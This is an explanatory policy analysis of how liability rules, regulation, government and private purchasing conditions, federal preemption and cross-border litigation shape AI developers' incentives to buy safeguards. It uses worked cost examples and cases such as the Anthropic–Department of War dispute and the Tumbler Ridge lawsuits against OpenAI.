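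California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings.

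The table assumes that the developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, spent $1 billion on computing power to train its model, and commits one violation by leaving out the safeguard.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Penalty in the example | Chance of a penalty that makes the safeguard worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $300 million | Above 10% |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
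| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $100 million, then $300 million | Above 30%, then above 10% |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, and a 2% chance of paying it would be enough.

SB 1047 was weaker than its penalty figures suggest, because its largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that left out a safeguard but had no accident would probably have paid nothing. Florida's attorney general is now seeking a law that would likewise apply after harm occurs. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that it would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved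 in crimes.

Stricter rules also have drawbacks. In Tsoy's model of a language-model supplier and its business customers, a minimum safety level raises safety spending whether it applies to the supplier or the customers. A very strict minimum also cuts their profits, which could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition between customers. Neither result shows how to regulate catastrophic risk, which Tsoy's model leaves out.

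### Which risks suit courts and which suit regulators

The four factors that Shavell (1984) gave for choosing between liability and regulation point in different directions for AI.

| Factor | Better suited | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, with exceptions | Developers know their own models best, but governments may know more about weapons and hostile hackers |
| Whether the injurer could pay | Regulation, for catastrophes and small firms | The largest developers could pay for a $10 billion accident, but a start-up couldn't |
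| Whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit | Regulation | Victims of AI-written malware may never learn whose model the criminals used |
| What the system costs to run | Regulation for a few large developers, liability for many deployers | Regulators have to check everyone, while courts deal only with accidents that happen |

The cost of regulation depends on how many companies the regulator has to supervise. If it spent $20 million a year supervising five frontier developers, the benefit would exceed the spending if just one of them adopted the safeguard as a result, since the safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm for $30 million. Inspecting every clinic and furniture shop that uses a chatbot would cost far more and prevent much less harm.

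The strongest objection to detailed rules is that regulators don't know enough to write them well. Ball points out that laws often use the computing power spent on training to decide which models are dangerous, and that some of these thresholds missed reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to later stages of training. Ball would regulate frontier companies, including the models they use internally, instead of individual models. Disclosure rules require less knowledge, because a regulator can ask what a developer has found without already knowing the answer.

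Shavell concludes that governments should usually combine regulation with liability, and that obeying the rules should not excuse a company from paying for harm. If it did, no company would do more than the rules required, even when it knew of a danger that the regulator had missed.

### Compliance in return for protection

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. Under Ball's proposal, governments would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be safe from tort claims over their customers' misuse, but not from claims under consumer-protection or civil-rights law. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, so governments could see which approach worked best.

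Suppose all the harm in the running example comes from misuse, and victims win one case in four. A body certifies any developer that buys the $30 million safeguard. The developer also knows of a second safeguard that is not part of the standard. It costs $10 million a year and would halve the remaining harm.

| What the developer buys | Expected harm to outsiders | Developer's cost under ordinary liability | Developer's cost with the safe harbour |
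|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | $200 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Only the certified safeguard | $100 million | $55 million | $30 million |
| Only the other safeguard | $100 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Both | $50 million | $52.5 million | $40 million |

Under ordinary liability, the developer buys only the cheaper safeguard. The safe harbour makes it buy only the certified one, which costs $20 million more and leaves outsiders with the same harm. Buying both would be best for society. If the certifying body required both, certification would cost $40 million, and the developer would do better to stay out of the scheme and pay $35 million. A compulsory rule would work better here. If the law required the $30 million safeguard, backed it with a large enough fine and left liability in place, the developer would buy both, because its total cost, including liability,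 would be $52.5 million with both safeguards and $55 million with only the required one.

With other numbers, a safe harbour could help. If the second safeguard didn't exist, the developer would buy the $30 million one to get certified, but wouldn't buy it under ordinary liability. Ball also expects private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a central regulator could. But a voluntary scheme attracts the developers with the most to lose from lawsuits, because a company with few assets gains little from protection against damages it couldn't pay.

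Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) would avoid that problem by making participation compulsory. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. An accident rate is a workable target for self-driving cars but a poor one for a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.01%, because good and bad regulators alike would show no accidents for decades.

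Letting companies choose their regulator also invites leniency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less. An AI certifier's judgement is harder to check than a pollution reading, but governments could assign and pay certifiers in the same way.

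California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's proposal. The attorney general would have approved private certifying bodies and could have withdrawn approval from those that did poor work. Developers with certified models would have gained a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

Other bills require less in return for protection. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. A developer would qualify by publishing safety and transparency reports, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Senator Lummis's RISE Act similarly requires developers to publish information. Reports cost little compared with a $30 million safeguard,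 and a developer that is already protected saves nothing in damages by buying the safeguard.

A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives narrower protection. When the state sues a company under the law, the company has a defence if it discovered its own violation through testing, including simulated attacks. This reduces one disincentive to investigate, but it doesn't protect the company from claims by victims.

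A developer that follows the official code of practice under the EU's AI Act can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements, but compliance doesn't stop victims from suing under the Product Liability Directive.

### How a federal law could remove state duties

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. If it does so without creating federal duties, developers have fewer legal duties than before. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it from a larger package by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

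More recent proposals would pair preemption of state laws with federal duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have preempted state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would override state rules for developers on incident reporting, disclosure of catastrophic risks and outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would leave in place ordinary tort law, state rules for deployers and laws protecting children. A Senate proposal from Senator Blackburn's office would also impose federal duties on catastrophic risk and preempt state ones.

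For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would be much stricter than SB 53. They would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, and would get no immunity in return. The government could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. The $30 million safeguard would then be worth buying if the chance of that penalty were more than about 8%.

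The federal bill would leave some smaller developers with fewer duties than they have now. It would require a published safety framework only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A company with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of such spending needs a framework under SB 53 but would not need one under the federal bill, and states could no longer require it. The bill would also let a federal official raise its thresholds, which could release more companies from both federal and state duties. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government's willingness to act.

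No such bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September but that none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats some state rules as already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 remains in force, but federal pressure can lead a state to weaken its law without a court ruling.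 In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because legislators had already delayed the Act in 2025.

Democrats take control of the House in January, and Trahan now wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could keep rules that protect people more, though someone would have to decide which rules those are. SB 53 covers the company with $600 million in revenue, which the federal framework requirement would not cover, but SB 53's fines are far smaller.

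## Purchasing conditions set by governments and large customers

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and a customer can set conditions without waiting for legislation. The threat of losing the contract works like a fine. Leaving out a required safeguard costs the supplier an expected qπ a year, where π is the contract's yearly profit and q is the chance that the buyer notices and cancels. If π is $40 million, the $30 million safeguard in the running example is worth buying only if q is above 75%. If q is 25%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the supplier does better to sign the contract and leave the safeguard out.

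Customers can add to each other's influence because one safeguard may satisfy them all. Four such contracts, each with a 25% chance of discovery, would make the safeguard worth $40 million. But π counts only profit that the supplier can't replace. If a developer is short of computing power, it might resell the capacity to another customer for a profit of $35 million, so losing the contract would cost it only $5 million.

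### One model for everyone, or a special version

A purchasing condition protects outsiders most when the developer changes the product it sells to everyone. Suppose a government requires a safeguard and accounts for 5% of a model's use, and harm is proportional to use. Adding the safeguard to every copy prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, while adding it only to a government version prevents $5 million. If the government version costs $10 million and changing every copy costs $30 million, the developer will choose the government version.

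Training a frontier model is expensive, so a condition about training will probably affect every customer. The same is true of a condition about protecting the model's weights from theft. Filters, monitoring and usage policies are much cheaper to vary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security users. Its monitoring system records risk scores but can't intervene, and its usage policy has fewer restrictions than the commercial one. These safeguards are weaker than the ordinary product's because the customer wanted a model that refused less.

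### What governments ask suppliers to show

| Instrument | What the supplier must provide | Who checks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | A usage policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report bad answers | The agency buying the model | Untruthful or politically biased answers |
| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause (October 2026) | Protection of government data, and notice of weakened guardrails | The contracting officer, with government tests if wanted | Data leaks, but also bias, accuracy and "safety" |
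| EU model contract clauses (2025 version) | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity | The public body or its auditor | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Access to the software for tests and audits | The department, with independent reviewers for all but the lowest-impact systems | Wrong or unfair decisions about people |

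None of these instruments makes a supplier show that its model won't help someone build a pathogen or attack a power grid.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a US memorandum, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". It directs agencies to make truthfulness and ideological neutrality conditions of payment, so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Agencies may also ask for bias test results. An agency could learn about a catastrophic risk from the model documentation, which often lists other risks the developer has found, but the memorandum doesn't direct agencies to act on such a risk. National security systems are exempt.

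The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote the clause that comes closest to addressing catastrophic harm. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government can test the model for safety and stop using it at any time. The reporting duty covers only changes, so a supplier doesn't have to report that a model never had a particular safeguard. If the government cancels an order because of the supplier's failings, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

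The clause also lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that people could understand this phrase very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A vague condition makes the contract riskier for every supplier, but none of them can tell from it what to fix.

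The EU's model clauses are voluntary. A city buying software to assess benefit claims, for example, can add them to its contract. They come in a full version for high-risk uses and a lighter one for others. The clauses leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract. Canada's directive binds federal departments, which must keep the right to test proprietary software and to have outsiders audit it. Both focus on particular uses of AI, so they put more pressure on the company that builds the benefits software than on the developer of the model inside it.

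American agencies have the same difficulty when they buy through resellers. Vought acknowledges that how much an agency can find out then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. GSA tries to solve this by requiring its supplier to pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the supplier must collect statements of compliance from these subcontractors and report a material violation within 72 hours. The statements are useful only if subcontractors face some risk for signing false ones.

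### What happened when defence suppliers certified themselves

The US Defense Department has tried this approach with cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to use 110 security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. In 2020 it also began requiring them to report a compliance score, which could range from −203 to 110.

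MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors, 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which sells help with these rules, commissioned the survey.

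Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The table shows four settlements, all of which began with a whistleblower.

| Supplier | Year | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million |
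| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million |

Settlements don't establish that the allegations were true, and nobody knows how many false certificates went undetected. But the cases suggest that rewards for insiders can raise q when a buyer rarely inspects. Such rewards could also work for AI developers' staff. However, a developer that saves $30 million a year by omitting a safeguard would not worry much about paying a $9 million settlement once.

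The department eventually decided that self-certification was not enough. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, will require about a third of the companies it covers to pass an outside assessment. It is not yet known whether this will reduce thefts of information. AI buyers have no equivalent of the 110 controls, so an outside assessor would have less to check.

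### What private buyers demand, and whom it protects

Large companies commonly ask AI suppliers for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if someone sues the buyer. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient and the patient wins $20 million from the hospital, the supplier must cover that cost under the indemnity, so it has a reason to prevent such injuries. The indemnity doesn't help victims of malware that a different customer wrote with the same model, because they have no claim against the hospital.

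Some indemnities indirectly protect people outside the contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, but only if they kept its content filters on. Customers who want this protection leave the filters on, which also benefits authors whose work the model might otherwise copy.

A right to audit lets the buyer inspect a supplier's systems or send someone to do it. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to include this right in contracts for technology that supports critical functions, because a bank's failure can hurt people far beyond its own customers. Where no law sets the purpose of the audit, an auditor will mostly check what the buyer cares about, such as whether its data is safe and the service stays online. The results are usually confidential, so other customers and the public don't learn about a danger the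 auditor finds.

Buyers may also want time to test a new model before they lose access to the old one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the parts of the GSA clause that give the government notice of a change, access to the replacement and a chance to test it. Government conditions can spread to private contracts in this way, although Zava warns that private buyers can't assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

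Safety certificates and proof of insurance are easier to request, but proof of insurance is little help if the policy excludes AI, and safety certificates can even attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The seal was easy to get, and dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking honest. Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise effective private AI standards in their purchasing rules. This would make good certificates more valuable, but it would also increase the harm done by bad ones.

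Private contracts therefore protect outsiders mainly when the buyer would have to pay for their injuries or would lose business because of them.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A customer can also use the threat of a lost contract to make a developer remove a safeguard. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see how the department used its model.

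That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

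Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company regards the designation as punishment for its public views. Its lawyer argued on appeal that the government could simply have declined to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

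The department holds that a private company must not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic as increasingly hostile and warned that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

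Hegseth had used two statutes, so two courts heard the case. On 27 August the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and called the evidence for the designation "slim". By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" on 4 March, the day after the formal designation.

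On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

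Losing the contract was a modest penalty for refusing, since its maximum value was less than a seventh of what Anthropic paid to settle the authors' copyright case. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was a much larger threat, because Amazon and Google supply the company with computing power and also sell to the military. The California court ruled that ban unlawful. But lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, so the designation could still drive away customers who don't object to the company's limits.

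Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented the uses it objected to. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Amodei wrote to staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". If rivals accept terms that one developer rejects, that developer loses revenue and outsiders gain little protection.

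A supplier is in a stronger position when the buyer can't easily replace its product. By April, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

GSA considered a similar demand for civilian contracts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that an early draft of GSA's clause would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The June version pulled back from this. Such terms leave legislators to set the limits. If Congress banned the two uses that Anthropic refused, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them, and a developer wouldn't have to risk losing a contract to rule them out.

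## Why national law leaves harm abroad unpriced

An American law can make an American developer pay for harm, but many of the people its systems could hurt live in other countries. In the running example, a $30 million safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. If only a fifth of that harm falls where victims can make the developer pay, the safeguard saves the developer only $20 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

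Victims abroad may still recover part of their losses. If victims at home recover everything, the developer's yearly saving, in millions of dollars, is

100 × (h + (1 − h)r),

where h is the share of the harm that falls at home and r is the fraction of their losses that victims abroad recover. When h is 20%, the safeguard is worth buying once r exceeds 12.5%. Foreign victims can therefore change the developer's decision even if they do much worse in court than domestic ones.

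A government that counts only its own residents' losses may also choose weak rules. Suppose five countries each host one such developer, and the harm from each system falls equally on all five. If only one country requires the safeguard, its developer pays $30 million and its residents gain $20 million, so the country loses $10 million, although the other four gain $80 million in total. If all five require it, each pays $30 million and gains $100 million, for a net gain of $70 million. But a country that dropped the rule while the other four kept it would gain $80 million and pay nothing.

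American states seem to have behaved this way over rivers. The economist Hilary Sigman found in 2005 that when states took over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act, downstream water quality fell by about 4%. Tran (2026) warns in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that competition over AI between the United States and China could also encourage governments to push risks onto other countries to keep their lead.

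### A Canadian claim against an American developer

In February 2026, a mass shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims are suing OpenAI, which they say should have warned the police about the attacker. One family first sued in Canada, then withdrew that case when seven families filed in California in April, according to *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Knight, 2026). People who were at the scene filed thirty more complaints in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The province sued later that month.

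A victim first needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. Such a court is easy to find in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A victim who sues at home must show that the developer is connected to that place. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, explains how an Ontario court found such a connection when newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright. At this early stage, it was enough that some of OpenAI's companies collected data from Canadian websites and sold services to people in Ontario. Sookman objects that Canada's Supreme Court has required a physical presence for a company to carry on business somewhere. But Ontario's appeal court let the case proceed in November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). A victim's living in Canada is not enough by itself. In *Judgment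 on appeal* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Ontario's courts had no jurisdiction over foreign companies that a Canadian traveller sued after an injury abroad.

A court with jurisdiction can still decline a case if another country's courts are much better placed to hear it (forum non conveniens). OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss litigation over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting on this ground. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuit* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that a California court cannot summon many of the witnesses. In the Ontario case, OpenAI had argued that the newspapers should sue in the United States.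 The two positions are compatible, since the company said it had trained its models outside Ontario, but they show that a developer can contest the location wherever foreigners sue.

On 3 December the judge refused to keep the plaintiffs' briefs on this question secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also argued four days later that it owed no duty to warn the police, because it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone.

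Older cases suggest how much it matters where a claim is heard. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed a judge to dismiss claims over the deaths of Scottish air-crash victims so that they could be heard in Scotland, even though Scottish law was less favourable to the families. After a gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York judge sent the claims against Union Carbide to India. The Indian government sought more than $3 billion and settled for $470 million. In 1987, the law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers about cases that American courts had dismissed in this way and found that fewer than 4% had reached trial abroad.

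The court that keeps the case must then choose which country's law sets the damages. According to iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026), the estates of murdered children can't sue for damages in British Columbia, and awards for pain and suffering there are capped at about C$470,000. Suing in California doesn't guarantee damages under Californian law, because the state's judges compare each government's interest in applying its own law. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages for a Mexican man's death, reasoning that Mexico had no defendants of its own to protect. That reasoning helps the Tumbler Ridge families, but the death in *Hurtado* happened in California rather than Mexico.

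Proof is also harder to get from abroad. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. By December the province had attached the full logs to its complaint in California, and the judge had refused to keep all the quoted conversations secret. Victims who sue at home can ask an American federal court to order an American company to hand over evidence, but they first have to know which company has it, and victims of AI-written malware may not.

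Finally, the victims have to collect any damages they win. The families could enforce a Californian judgment directly against OpenAI's assets, but they would have to ask a court in California to enforce a Canadian one. A state statute lets judges enforce most foreign awards of money, though not fines, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure. The federal SPEECH Act of 2010 also stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with the First Amendment or Section 230. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses could therefore win damages in Germany but be unable to collect them in the United States.

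The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose that courts accept 60% of foreign victims' claims, that victims prove half of those, that the law compensates half of each loss, and that victims collect 80% of what they win. Foreign victims then recover 12% of their losses, so the safeguard saves the developer $9.6 million abroad and $20 million at home. The total of $29.6 million is still less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The developer would buy it if victims proved 55% of the accepted claims instead of 50%.

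A foreign claim may have some effect even before a court decides it. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised better detection of banned users who return, and procedures for referring threats to the police. However, the publicity and the Canadian government's anger could explain these promises just as well as the lawsuits.

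### What the Hague Judgments Convention covers

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce certain judgments from one another's courts without re-examining the merits. Britain reproduced the text in *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024). The table shows how the Convention's main rules apply to AI.

| Judgment against an AI developer | Must other members enforce it? |
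|---|---|
| Compensation for an injury, from a court in the developer's home country | Generally yes |
| Compensation for an injury, from a court where the victim lives | Only if the act that directly caused the injury happened there, or the developer has another link, such as a local branch or acceptance of the court's jurisdiction |
| Damages for defamation, loss of privacy or copyright infringement | No |
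| Punitive damages | No, a court may refuse |
| A regulator's fine | No |

The rule on injuries is the most serious limitation for AI. If a developer trains and runs a model in one country and the model injures someone in another, the developer will argue that it acted at home. A local subsidiary may not help the victim, because the treaty counts only branches without a separate legal identity.

The exclusions also remove most of the cross-border AI claims that people have brought outside North America. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for infringing copyright by reproducing song lyrics. The treaty also excludes nuclear damage and pollution from ships, but other treaties cover those.

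Membership is narrower still. HCCH's official list, *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments in Civil or Commercial Matters*, shows that the European Union and all its members except Denmark have joined, along with Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay and three small European states. The United States, Russia and Israel have signed but not ratified. Canada and China are not on the list, so the Convention does not help the families of Tumbler Ridge. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) expects more countries to join in time.

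### Developers with no local assets

An American victim of a foreign developer may be worse off than a Canadian victim of OpenAI. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the company, although it had sold its machines across the US through a distributor. Even if a court has jurisdiction, a developer with no American assets can ignore the case and lose by default, leaving the victims to seek enforcement in its home country. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but no treaty obliges them to.

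Regulators can also struggle to enforce fines against foreign companies. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition system using photographs it had collected from the internet. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined it more than €90 million between them. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine of €30.5 million unenforceable.

Courts can more easily enforce judgments against a foreign company that wants to keep selling in their country. Thousands of American homeowners sued the Chinese company Taishan Gypsum over defective plasterboard. Taishan ignored an early judgment, and in 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. It paid the early judgment in 2015 and agreed in 2019 to settle most of the remaining claims for $248 million.

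A developer that gives away a model's weights may have no assets or sales to lose in the country where the model causes harm. Victims then have to sue the local companies that use the model. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives false advice, the firm is easier to sue than Meta, whose responsibility is legally unsettled. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive writes this approach into law for defective products from outside the EU, by letting victims claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Liability gives a local company a reason to choose a safer model, but the company may be unable to pay and can't retrain the model as the developer could. If a criminal downloads the weights, victims have no such company to sue.

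### When a government does the harm

Governments also build and use AI, and a rule called state immunity generally prevents courts in one country from trying another country's government. American law makes exceptions for a foreign state's commercial activities and for some injuries in the United States. But in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected an American's computer in Maryland with spyware. The exception for injuries covers only wrongs committed entirely in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly acted partly from abroad. A claim over an attack by a foreign government's AI agents would probably fail for the same reason.

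A private supplier doesn't share the immunity of the governments it sells to, so it can be liable when they are not. In 2021 another appeals court refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, when WhatsApp sued it.

Victims abroad do little better in the government's own courts. The United States allows many negligence claims against itself, but not for injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if officials made the careless decision in Washington. The Hague Convention does not affect state immunity and excludes the activities of armed forces.

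Weil considers liability a weak restraint on governments' use of AI, even where a government agrees to be held liable, because officials respond more to political pressure than to the cost of damages. The problem would grow if governments took over the leading AI laboratories. Weil thinks governments' use of AI will need other restraints, such as AI systems designed to obey the law.

### Would developers move to lenient countries?

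Weil also warns that AI development could shift to countries with weaker rules if liability became burdensome enough. Evidence from other industries suggests that some activity does move. The economist Rema Hanna found that when Congress tightened air-pollution law in the 1970s, it led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries. That shift was moderate, but shipping is far more mobile. Owners have registered over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, though few of them live there.

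An AI developer would have to do more than move its headquarters to escape liability, because victims can still seize its data centres, bank accounts and customer payments wherever it keeps them. Moving would gain little for a developer that still served Americans from American data centres.

Rules about how companies train models are easier to avoid. Getty Images dropped its main copyright claim against Stability AI during a 2025 trial in London because it lacked evidence that the company had trained its model in Britain. A law requiring safety tests during training would have the same weakness if it applied only to training within the country.

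Governments of large markets, however, can impose safety rules on foreign companies that do business there. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, Congress decided in 1990 to phase in double hulls for tankers visiting American ports, whatever flag they flew. Two years later an international convention adopted a similar requirement. The EU's AI Act likewise covers foreign developers that sell their models in Europe.

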